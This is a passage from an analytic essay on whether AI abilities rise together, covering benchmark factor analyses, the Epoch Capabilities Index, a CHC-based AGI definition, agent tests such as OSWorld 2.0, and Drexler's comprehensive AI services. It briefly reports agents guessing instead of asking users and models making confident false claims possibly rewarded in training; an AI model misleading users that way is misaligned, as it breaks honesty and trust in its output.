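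Zhu also checked whether a single number loses information. He hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, and a description with three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement was small but statistically significant. It also appeared for most of the academic benchmarks, but it reversed when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the economic scores less well. A single number therefore captures most, but not all, of the information in these tables.

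An ability that standard benchmarks omit may rise less closely with the others. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models puzzles adapted from psychological tests for people. The models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But results on one part, a visual puzzle that involves working out the missing picture in a grid, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. This is weak evidence because it comes from at most ten models, and the true correlation could be anywhere from clearly negative to about 0.7.

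The correlations depend as much on the choice of models as on the choice of tests. All of these studies sampled language models, most of them intended for general use. A chess program cannot take a law exam, and including many such specialized systems would make the correlations much weaker. The general factor describes the kind of system that developers have chosen to build. It does not show whether they could have reached the same abilities with separate systems.

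### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Across these 19 models, the first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in scores.

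He then divided the models by release date. Among the seven from March 2023 to March 2024 that had all five scores, the share is 92 per cent. Among the seven from April to September 2024 it is 77 per cent. Without the science test he could include a few more models and a later period:

| Period of release | Models | First component's share on four tests |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
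| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that all the laboratories used the same method in the earlier period, training larger networks on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later, some laboratories trained models to reason at length before answering, while others concentrated on programming or tool use. In the latest period, a second component seems to separate models that excel at long chains of reasoning from those that excel at recall. If he is right, abilities improved together in 2023 because the laboratories shared a method, and they could diverge further as laboratories adopt different ones.

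The evidence for this is thin. Four models are too few to estimate how four tests relate, and Krakauer acknowledges that he could not confirm the second component statistically in any period. He also argues that the fall from 92 to 77 per cent cannot come from newer models being better at everything, because there is almost no trend within six months. But only the later period lasted six months; the earlier one lasted thirteen, long enough for general progress to inflate the correlations. Test ceilings may also have contributed to the fall. Once most models score above 90 per cent on school arithmetic, as Krakauer points out, the test no longer separates them, and more of the remaining variation is due to chance.

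When Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on the five tests, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He takes this as another sign of specialisation, with models gaining one ability partly at the expense of another. But the subtraction produces most of that average by itself. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's remainders must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its general level on one test must be below it on at least one other. If the remainders on five tests are equally variable and add up to zero, their average correlation is exactly −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. The correlation was still 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate science, and 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming, but −0.80 between arithmetic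 and graduate science. Models seem to differ in their balance between hard reasoning and routine execution as well as in their general level.

The general factor did not disappear in 2024, since Zhu's figure of 79.4 per cent comes from a leaderboard nearly two years later. The figure doesn't show whether the factor weakened, because he used different tests and a different mix of models.

### One number per model

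The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, builds the general factor into its method. Its purpose is to compare models that never took the same tests. In the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model one number for capability, *C*, and each benchmark one number for difficulty, *D*. They predict a model's score with the formula

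score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and α is a number that sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With α equal to 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score about 88 per cent, and one two units below it about 12 per cent. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores, of which the paper had 1,324, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

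Under this formula, a model with a higher *C* should do better on every benchmark. The index therefore assumes that abilities rise together, so it cannot be evidence that they do. Ho and colleagues say that one number does not really capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity. The assumption can still be checked against how well the formula predicts scores. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explains on average 71 per cent of the variation.

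Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a benchmark that includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies were aiming for different strengths.

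Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Greg Burnham, found a similar division. Burnham ran a principal component analysis on benchmark scores and got one large component and a second that was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that rank high on the second, named after Anthropic's Claude models, are good at agentic tasks, which require many autonomous actions, but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. The method makes the two components uncorrelated, so a model can be strong in general and still have this uneven profile.

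A small second component can matter a great deal in practice. Its share of the variance depends on how much models differ and how many benchmarks measure it, and neither has much to do with how important the ability is. If nine of ten tests are exams and one measures the ability to run a project for a month, the tenth test can contribute at most a tenth of the total variance. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

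### What a strong factor shows

A strong factor does not by itself show that one ability helps another. Suppose that a model's skill at mathematics equals its scale (the computing power and data that went into it) plus some noise, and that its skill at law equals the same scale plus different noise. The noise stands for everything peculiar to one field, such as the quality of the textbooks in the training data. Let each noise term have a variance of 1, and let neither skill affect the other. If *V* is the variance of scale among the models in the sample, the correlation between the two skills is

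V / (V + 1)

In a sample with both small old models and large new ones, *V* might be 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Among models of similar size, *V* might be 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.2. With ten such skills, the first component would account for 82 per cent of the variance in the mixed sample and 28 per cent in the uniform one, even though nothing about the skills differs between the samples. The higher figure is close to what Zhu found, so common growth in scale could in principle produce the whole general factor in AI.

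Epoch AI warns that in its own comparisons, benchmarks with results spread thinly over many years show higher correlations because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

To measure the effect of size, Kearns compared the accuracy of 4,395 language models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score that each model's size would predict. A standard factor analysis of the original scores found one factor that tracked model size and accounted for 72 per cent of the common variance. When Kearns included size in his statistical model and let scores follow an S-shaped curve, he instead found three main factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. He concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac reported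 is best explained as a stand-in for scale.

His own results do not fully support that conclusion. He also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three main factors had 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve seems to have broken up the factor, and allowing for size made little difference. The drop in the average correlation is better evidence that size matters, but a good deal of correlation remains after accounting for size.

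Developers of leading models often keep parameter counts secret, so researchers studying them use release dates instead. When Krakauer removed the time trend from his 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. The same kind of adjustment to Zhu's data reduced the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This drop of 14.9 points fell just short of the 15 or more that Zhu had predicted. The near miss matters less than the uncertainty, since his data are compatible with anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When he kept only one entry per model, the drop was 24 points.

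The correlation that survives these corrections does not prove that abilities help one another, because size and release date are imperfect measures of scale. Suppose scale has a variance of 4, as in the mixed sample above, and release date accounts for half of it. Controlling for date would leave a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.67, even though neither skill affects the other. Krakauer's average correlation fell by a similar amount, from 0.82 to 0.71. Laboratories also train on much the same internet text and aim at the same well-known benchmarks, which would make scores rise together even among models of equal size and age.

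The corrections can also remove too much. Newer models are trained with better methods as well as more computing power, and if one of those methods improved reasoning in every field, adjusting for the release date would hide part of its effect. Zhu makes this point about his own adjustment.

A believer in the package claim may answer that the cause of the correlation does not matter. If larger scale improves nearly every ability, developers who keep adding scale will get nearly every ability, whether or not mathematics helps with law. This is a good argument for breadth, and it fits Alexander's observation that larger networks improve at many tasks together. But it holds only for improvements that come from scale or something equally general. If scale explains the correlation, a laboratory that spends its budget on training a model to write software would get better software but would have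 no reason to expect better legal advice.

Abilities with a common cause need not reach the human level at the same time. A correlation does not depend on the average score on each test. If every model's score in law were 30 points lower, the correlation with mathematics would be the same. Two abilities could therefore rise together and still pass the human level a decade apart, depending on where each started and how well people perform. Kearns's three main factors all grew with model size, but at different sizes. Simple counting and parsing improved in fairly small models, while tasks that require some common sense, such as recognising sarcasm, improved in larger ones. The ability to follow objects through a long series of swaps appeared mostly in the largest models.

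### Training in one field and testing in another

Researchers could test whether abilities are really coupled by changing one and measuring the others. They would start with several copies of the same model, train some further on mathematics, and give the rest the same amount of training on unrelated text. Then they would test every copy on law. All the copies would have the same original scale and release date, so neither could explain a difference between the groups.

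If the mathematics group ends up 10 points ahead in mathematics and 6 points ahead in law, some of what the model learned in mathematics has carried over to law, which researchers call transfer. If the gain in law is zero, the correlation between the two subjects on leaderboards must have another cause. The gain could also be negative if the new training overwrote something the model needed for law.

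Training in mathematics might improve legal reasoning even if training in law did nothing for mathematics. A correlation between the two abilities cannot reveal this, because it is the same in both directions. Measuring transfer across all fields would therefore require an experiment in each direction for every pair. An AI that improved itself would presumably practise programming and AI research most, so the most important experiments for the package claim would test whether training in those skills improves all the others.

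Experimenters would have to identify what had transferred. A model trained on mathematics might simply learn to work through a problem at length before answering, which could raise its scores on any test where longer reasoning helps. The gain would be real and extend across fields, but it might happen only once, because a model that had already learned the habit from programming would gain little more of it from mathematics.

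The factor studies cannot replace such experiments. Zhu calls predicting one benchmark from the others a test of transfer, but he means that scores are related across models, and he did not train any model. Kearns cautions that his analysis is observational and cannot establish causes. He suggests intervening on the circuits inside a network that seem to support a particular capability. If disabling one circuit damaged mathematics, law and programming together, the three would share a process, much as Thomson supposed human abilities do. If each had its own circuits, their correlation across models would have to come from something other than shared circuits, such as scale.

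## Whether AI systems keep weak spots that hold the rest back

A strong general factor describes how AI models differ from one another but does not show how any of them compares with people. Suppose a typical human scores 5 on each of three abilities and three successive models score as follows.

| | Mathematics | Law | Running a long project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First model | 3 | 2 | 1 |
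| Second model | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Third model | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The models rank in the same order on every test, and the correlations between tests are perfect. Yet the third model is more than twice as good as a human at mathematics and worse than a human at running a project. A gap like this wouldn't show up in a single index of capability either. Epoch AI's index gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro about 155 points and Claude Opus 4.1 about 144, but these scores don't show whether either model can organise a house move.

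### Ten abilities and two models

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with people one ability at a time. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from more than a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100 would mean AGI.

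| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing memories, which includes recalling yesterday's conversation or keeping to a format agreed earlier in the week. Both produced ideas fluently but got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. GPT-5 could recognise and generate images but scored zero for visual reasoning, such as mentally rotating a shape. Because no ability can earn more than 10 points, the table shows where the models fall short of people but not how far they exceed them.

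Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can mask its weaknesses through workarounds they call "capability contortions". A model that cannot store memories can reread a very long record of past work each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. An observer might think either model has a good memory. But rereading takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

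They concede that other weights would be reasonable, and that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory at all. The list may also omit abilities that nearly all adults share, because factor analysis finds abilities on which people differ. For example, if nearly all adults can remember the purpose of an errand while carrying it out, their scores on that ability will vary little, and a test designer could easily leave it out even though a machine might lack it.

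Nobody seems to have published comparable scores for 2026 models. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that GPT-5.4, running in software that lets it act autonomously, would score higher, especially on memory, but still below 100. Google DeepMind has proposed its own framework, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, say the field lacks empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence.

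### How far a strength can stand in for a weakness

Adding up points assumes that a gain in one ability makes up for an equal loss in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a generalised mean, which can relax this assumption by degrees. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

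With *p* equal to 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. Lower values of *p* give more influence to the weakest ability, until only the minimum counts. For a machine that scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the results are:

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Weak ability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
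| One strong ability rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of a tenth of a point raises the overall score by the same amount whichever ability improves. Under the geometric mean, doubling one ability makes up for halving another. Under the harmonic mean, one weak ability limits the overall score. With one ability at 0.1, this machine could never score above 0.4, however good the other three became.

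The right mean depends on how the work is organised. If the scores are chances of success and each job uses one of the four abilities, picked at random, the machine will succeed at 70 per cent of its jobs. If every job needs all four abilities in turn, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7 per cent, the same as if all four abilities scored 0.52. If the scores are speeds and a job has four equal stages, the machine's overall speed is 0.30, because the slow stage takes three quarters of the time.

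Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. (The 58 is a point higher than the figure in the table above.) The averaged scores are low largely because of how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores were, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of the human level. With that floor, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 per cent. A floor of one hundredth would raise that to 39 per cent and the overall score to about 36. Nobody knows whether GPT-5's long-term memory is nearer to a millionth of a person's or a hundredth.

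### Abilities that the training data leave out

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) attributes the uneven abilities of AI models to what they learn from. Text and images record the results of human thinking much better than the thinking itself. "Dark matter" refers to mental functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from what they produce. These include lifelong learning, common sense, emotional intelligence, the flexibility to abandon a failing approach, and metacognition (monitoring and correcting one's own thinking).

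Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but usually filled it with invalid positions. In one example, it is White's turn and Black is already in check, which the rules of chess do not allow. The program had loaded a library that could have validated the positions. A novice programmer might struggle with the board but would make sure that people could practise endgames on it. This is an anecdote, and Mineault and colleagues expected that newer models might get this task right.

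Their statistical evidence concerns long tasks. If a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work, its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. The length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time should then be ln(1.25)/ln(2), or about 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had ratios of about 0.3. Models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos have ratios of about 0.2, and people about 0.04. A lower ratio means that success falls off more slowly on very long tasks. If the curves belong to the Weibull family, which statisticians often use for failures over time, we can work out the success rate on tasks ten times as long as the one at which success is even:

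| Ratio of the 80% length to the 50% length | Success on tasks ten times the 50% length |
|---|---|
| 0.32 (constant risk) | 0.1% |
| 0.2 (GPT-4 to Mythos) | 3% |
| 0.04 (people) | 21% |

Mineault and colleagues suggest that people do better because they notice and fix their mistakes. Differences between people could also produce the same curve. If some lack the knowledge for a task and fail early, those still working after an hour are mostly the competent ones, and their risk of failure will be lower even if nobody fixes a mistake.

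The ratio stayed the same while the task length at which models succeed half the time rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Mythos. On the same Weibull curve, the chance of completing a one-hour task rose from about 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. Models are still weak on tasks that are long for them, but a task now has to be much longer to expose that weakness.

### Why users cannot tell where a model will fail

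In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans offers an explanation for why a model can answer one question well and fail on another that looks almost the same. He treats questions as points on a line. The model knows the answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by interpolating between them. The expected squared error at any point is the distance to the nearest known point on the left times the distance to the nearest known point on the right, divided by the distance between those two known points. In the middle of a gap 8 units long, the error is 2, and half a unit from either end it is about 0.47.

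If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But 80 per cent of the walk is on the long spans, so the average length of the span a walker is on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. A benchmark that gave every span equal weight would make the bridge look safer than it is. Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres and make the crossing much safer, but 80 per cent of the walk would still be on the long spans. Gans thinks this is why better average scores coexist with surprising failures. A user who could see the pylons would stay off the long spans, but most users see only an average score. Gans shows that learning the layout by trial and error can be slow when the tasks vary in many ways.

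His conclusion about scaling depends on new knowledge being spread as unevenly as the old. A developer who knew where the long spans were could do better by adding pylons only there. One extra pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span gives spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres and an experienced average of 3.6 metres, nearly as good as the 3.4 metres from doubling the number of pylons everywhere. Weak spots that someone has found and measured should therefore improve faster than those nobody has noticed.

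### A test with long tasks at a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests AI agents on 108 computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and a bank account, reacting to a message that arrives halfway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency.

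Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives an agent credit for each checkpoint it satisfies. Full completion, which Epoch AI reports as "binary accuracy", counts a task only if the agent satisfies every checkpoint. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original tests of June 2026, had a partial score of 54.8 per cent and fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks. It had scored 83.5 per cent on an older benchmark with short tasks.

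According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped the final check. They seldom failed at clicking or coding. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. These results fit the account of missing metacognition and come from many more tasks than the chess example.

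Near misses explain only some of the failures. Assuming the fully completed tasks earned full credit, Opus 4.8 averaged about 43 per cent on the rest. A single early mistake can spoil many later checkpoints, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model made one mistake or several.

Later scores are higher but harder to compare. XLANG Lab's official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), so the newer results come from developers. The tracker Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 per cent for partial credit and 41.7 per cent for full completion, on a version with modified tasks and grading. It lists the agent Simular Sai about 5 points lower on partial credit, at 73.0 per cent, but about 13 points lower on full completion, at 28.25 per cent. OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which Steel.dev identifies as a partial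 score on a subset of the tasks, so it gives little indication of how many tasks Astra finishes.

### Whether the weakest ability governs

Skeptics can argue from such results that real work requires getting every step right. An expense claim with the wrong amount is useless even if the other 26 checkpoints pass. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. Khoja and Hiscott, who expect rapid progress, also accept in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. Todd lists tasks that AI still did worse than almost any human in early 2026, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, piloting a drone, or running a vending machine while a customer tries to cheat it.

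However, the skeptics' case for a gradual takeoff gets weaker if a system's weakest ability alone determines its output. A machine that scores 40, 60, 300 and 4 on four abilities, where a human scores 5 on each, would have an output of 4, slightly below human. If one discovery raised the last ability to 40, output would rise to 40, eight times the human level, even though the other three abilities had been superhuman for years. Fourati's measure shows the same effect. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 30 per cent would add only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but would lift the geometric mean from 16 to about 55 per cent. A persistent weak spot therefore delays broadly superhuman AI but can also make its arrival more abrupt. The arrival is gradual only if the weak ability itself improves slowly or other weaknesses become the limit.

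### Which gaps have closed

Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary research and engineering will close nearly all the gaps in GPT-5's capability profile. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent in August 2025, closing 60 per cent of the gap to the human average of 88.9 in fifteen months. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, scores rose from 38.8 per cent for GPT-4o to 59.7 per cent for GPT-5, still below the human average. Scores on new puzzles can also rise quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on one set in spring 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and later models have scored far higher.

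Other gaps have lasted longer. When Khoja and Hiscott wrote, the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, which tests whether they can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 per cent of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while Claude models gave far fewer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that GPT-5.5 had the highest factual accuracy it had recorded but hallucinated more than other leading models. OpenAI's models had thus improved faster at recalling facts than at recognising what they did not know. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar weakness in AI systems generally, but adds that some false answers may come from training that rewards confident claims rather than from a lack of ability.

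Long-term memory is the hardest case for the optimists. Khoja and Hiscott admit that it needs a breakthrough, though perhaps only one on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja puts the chance of an AGI score above 95 at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. That score would require at least half marks for memory, since each ability can contribute at most 10 points. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident. In *Continual Learning*, the blogger chrhenning objects that an ability stuck at zero has no trend to extrapolate. That justifies wide uncertainty about the date, but it doesn't show that the date is far off, because GPT-4 also scored zero for reasoning and GPT-5 scored 7 two years later.

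Adding tools or combining models can fill some gaps without any change to the models. Khoja and Hiscott report that the leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text, so a program that described pictures well would remove much of that weakness. For *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models, most of them already outdated, for as many ideas as possible on 155 scientific questions. Different models did best in different sciences, and combinations of models produced more ideas than any single one. Another model judged whether the ideas were new and coherent, but nobody tested whether they would work.

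A tool helps an AI system only if the system recognises when to use it. The chess program had a library for checking positions but did not use it, and the agents in OSWorld 2.0 could have asked the user but guessed instead. Weak metacognition is therefore harder to fix with external tools than weak vision or factual recall, although a developer can force a check at fixed points, as a pilot's checklist does.

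The opponents' last reply is that AI could transform or endanger the world without a full set of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an AI able to design a pandemic pathogen, or one able to attack power grids and financial systems, might arrive before AGI. Todd argues that AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and gives this about a 25 per cent chance before 2029. The reply is persuasive about danger, but opponents who make it give up the claim that superhuman abilities would be broad from the start.

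Even a narrow set of abilities has a weakest one, but that weakness matters less when failed attempts do little harm and success is easy to recognise. An agent that succeeds 20.6 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 68 per cent of the time, though a model that keeps making the same mistake would gain less. Someone searching for a software flaw can try repeatedly and keep the attempt that works. Retrying is less useful for filing expense claims, because an employee who submits several in the hope that one is right has to account for the wrong ones.

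## One general system or many specialized services

Tools and other models can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, so a collection of AI systems might do superhuman work in nearly every field even if no single system could. AI would then have the breadth that the package claim requires, but spread over many systems.

### General intelligence as a collection of services

Drexler (2019) develops this possibility at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A self-driving car, for example, relies on separate services for perception, planning and guidance. He argues that such services could multiply and improve until together they did practically everything people wanted, at a superhuman level. He calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

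Drexler's argument depends on defining general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A program can build another program without changing itself, although we tend to think of learning as something a mind does to itself because people learn that way. General intelligence could therefore be one more service, that of developing new services. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) wrote that the C in CAIS "does the work of 'G' in AGI".

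Suppose a hospital wants a system that schedules its operating theatres. One service would interpret the request and ask about anything unclear, and another would suggest designs. Others would build and test the system, monitor it in use and collect feedback for the next version. None would need to be good at everything, and the finished scheduler would not need to be able to build AI.

A service can also have broad knowledge and still perform only a narrow task. In Drexler's example, a service that translates scientific papers would do better if it understood chemistry, history and psychology, and a superhuman one might draw on most of human knowledge but would still only translate text.

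He explains how so many services could work together by picturing tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor. Software would convert a request into a list of numbers that gives its position, then look up the nearest services. In 2019, one algorithm could already find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million entries within milliseconds. If a request fell into a gap between tiles, a slower service would train a new system to fill it. If that failed, an even slower and more expensive service would do the necessary AI research.

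### What is possible and what is likely

Drexler's claim that a collection of services could match any general agent is close to true by definition, because what he counts as a service includes coordinating other services, providing a single, seamless interface to them, and even building a general agent. The claim is useful against anyone who thinks superhuman ability must belong to one mind, but we can't infer from it what developers will build.

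His more modest forecast is that services will come first, because they grow out of ordinary research and engineering. He thinks companies and armies have surprisingly little practical reason to want a general agent once they can buy the services. But he writes that people have dreamed of AGI for so long that someone will probably build it "unless actively prevented". He expects superhuman services to exist before a general agent does, including some that could contain it.

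The slides describe the framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". Drexler recommends bounded services partly because he thinks they are safer, since people can test them separately and use some to check others. Safety is a reason to want such services, but developers under commercial pressure may not act on it. Some buyers will also have a use for a general agent. For instance, someone who just wants more money may prefer a system that finds its own ways to earn it over a catalogue of services.

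The forecast also assumes that automated AI development could produce a superhuman service in any field. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence. If he is right, the range of superhuman services could still have large gaps after AI systems took over AI development.

### Why industries seldom have one supplier

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson compares this dispute to an old one about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giants that ran everything. Many people still find this plausible, but according to Hanson, most scholars don't think unregulated firms would become huge.

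Economists explain the size of firms partly by whether they make things or buy them. A car maker tends to make a part itself if the part's design must change whenever the car's does, or if a contract couldn't specify what it needs, but it buys standard bolts from someone else. Hanson argues that smaller suppliers tend to be more efficient unless there is a reason like these to be large. He asks how "lumpy" tasks are, meaning how many of them a single supplier must do together to do them well. He accuses people who worry about AI risk of ignoring the history of firms and software and assuming that AI will be "a glorious new shiny unified thing".

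The comparison puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it also suggests a way to meet it. Firms are limited in size partly because managers have limited attention and good employees are scarce, but a developer can copy a good AI system as many times as it can pay for the computers to run it. Software also costs a great deal to create and little to reproduce, which favours large suppliers. Hanson himself lists other reasons technology firms grow large, including pooled patents and the fixed costs of complying with regulation.

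Even a monopoly would not establish that superintelligence would be one system, because a giant firm could own a thousand separate programs. A single program that did everything could also belong to a small firm. Hanson's evidence is about how many tasks a supplier takes on, and it is relevant to the breadth of a single system only if the same coordination problems arise inside software.

### The case for specialists

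Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that limited resources favour specialists in nature, markets and machine learning. They write that the AI that folds our proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". Their main empirical example is AlphaFold, a system designed and trained to predict protein shapes, which set a new standard of accuracy in that field.

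The skeptics rely partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem covers every possible problem, including a vast number with no pattern. The jobs people pay for are a tiny, highly patterned subset of all possible problems. A method could be best at all of those jobs and do badly only on problems nobody has, so the theorem gives little reason to expect separate systems for law and medicine.

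Their point about "negative transfer" is more practical. Two tasks may compete for space in a network, or training on one may change the network's parameters in ways that make it worse at the other. Some developers therefore divide a network into parts and send each input to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialization, and they accept that a general system could match a specialist if it specialized internally. This is a large concession, because a model with a thousand specialized parts is still one system if one company trains it, sells it and can direct all its abilities at a single goal.

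Some skeptics also answer an objection based on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They accept the observation, but distinguish relying on expert knowledge from training a system for a narrow task. A developer may need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system and still do best by training it only on proteins. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, used the same learning method to master chess, shogi and Go with almost no human knowledge of strategy, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

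Specialized systems can also be cheaper. If a small system cost $2 million to build, did one task as well as a general model, and saved one cent per use, it would pay for itself after 200 million uses. That would make sense for a bank screening billions of payments, but not for one writing a few thousand unusual contracts. A narrow system is also easier to test, because its users can list most of the situations it will have to handle.

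Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and at useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This ideal is less opposed to the package claim than the paper's title suggests. If a system needed five years to master each new field, it would produce specialists slowly, one after another. If it needed only an afternoon, its owner could, with enough computers, have superhuman specialists in a hundred fields by the end of the week.

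### The case for one general system

Hanson quotes several critics of Drexler who expect a general system to win. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that services would come first, since structured systems need less computing power. But he thought deep learning had shown that training one network on a whole task eventually beats dividing the task into parts by hand. This had happened in computer vision and language processing, he wrote, and he expected a single AGI agent to outperform services at most tasks. Another critic argued that if many services need similar faculties, unifying them is more efficient.

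How much a developer saves by unifying them depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose that each of *N* specialists costs one unit to train, and that a fraction *c* of the training is the same for all of them, such as learning to read and to follow instructions. Training them separately costs *N* units. One general system that learns the common part once costs

*c* + *N* × (1 − *c*)

If ten tasks have 80 per cent in common, the general system needs 2.8 units of resources instead of 10. If they have only 10 per cent in common, it needs 9.1, and a little negative transfer could outweigh the saving. The saving doesn't require skill in one field to improve skill in another, though such transfer would strengthen the case for a general system.

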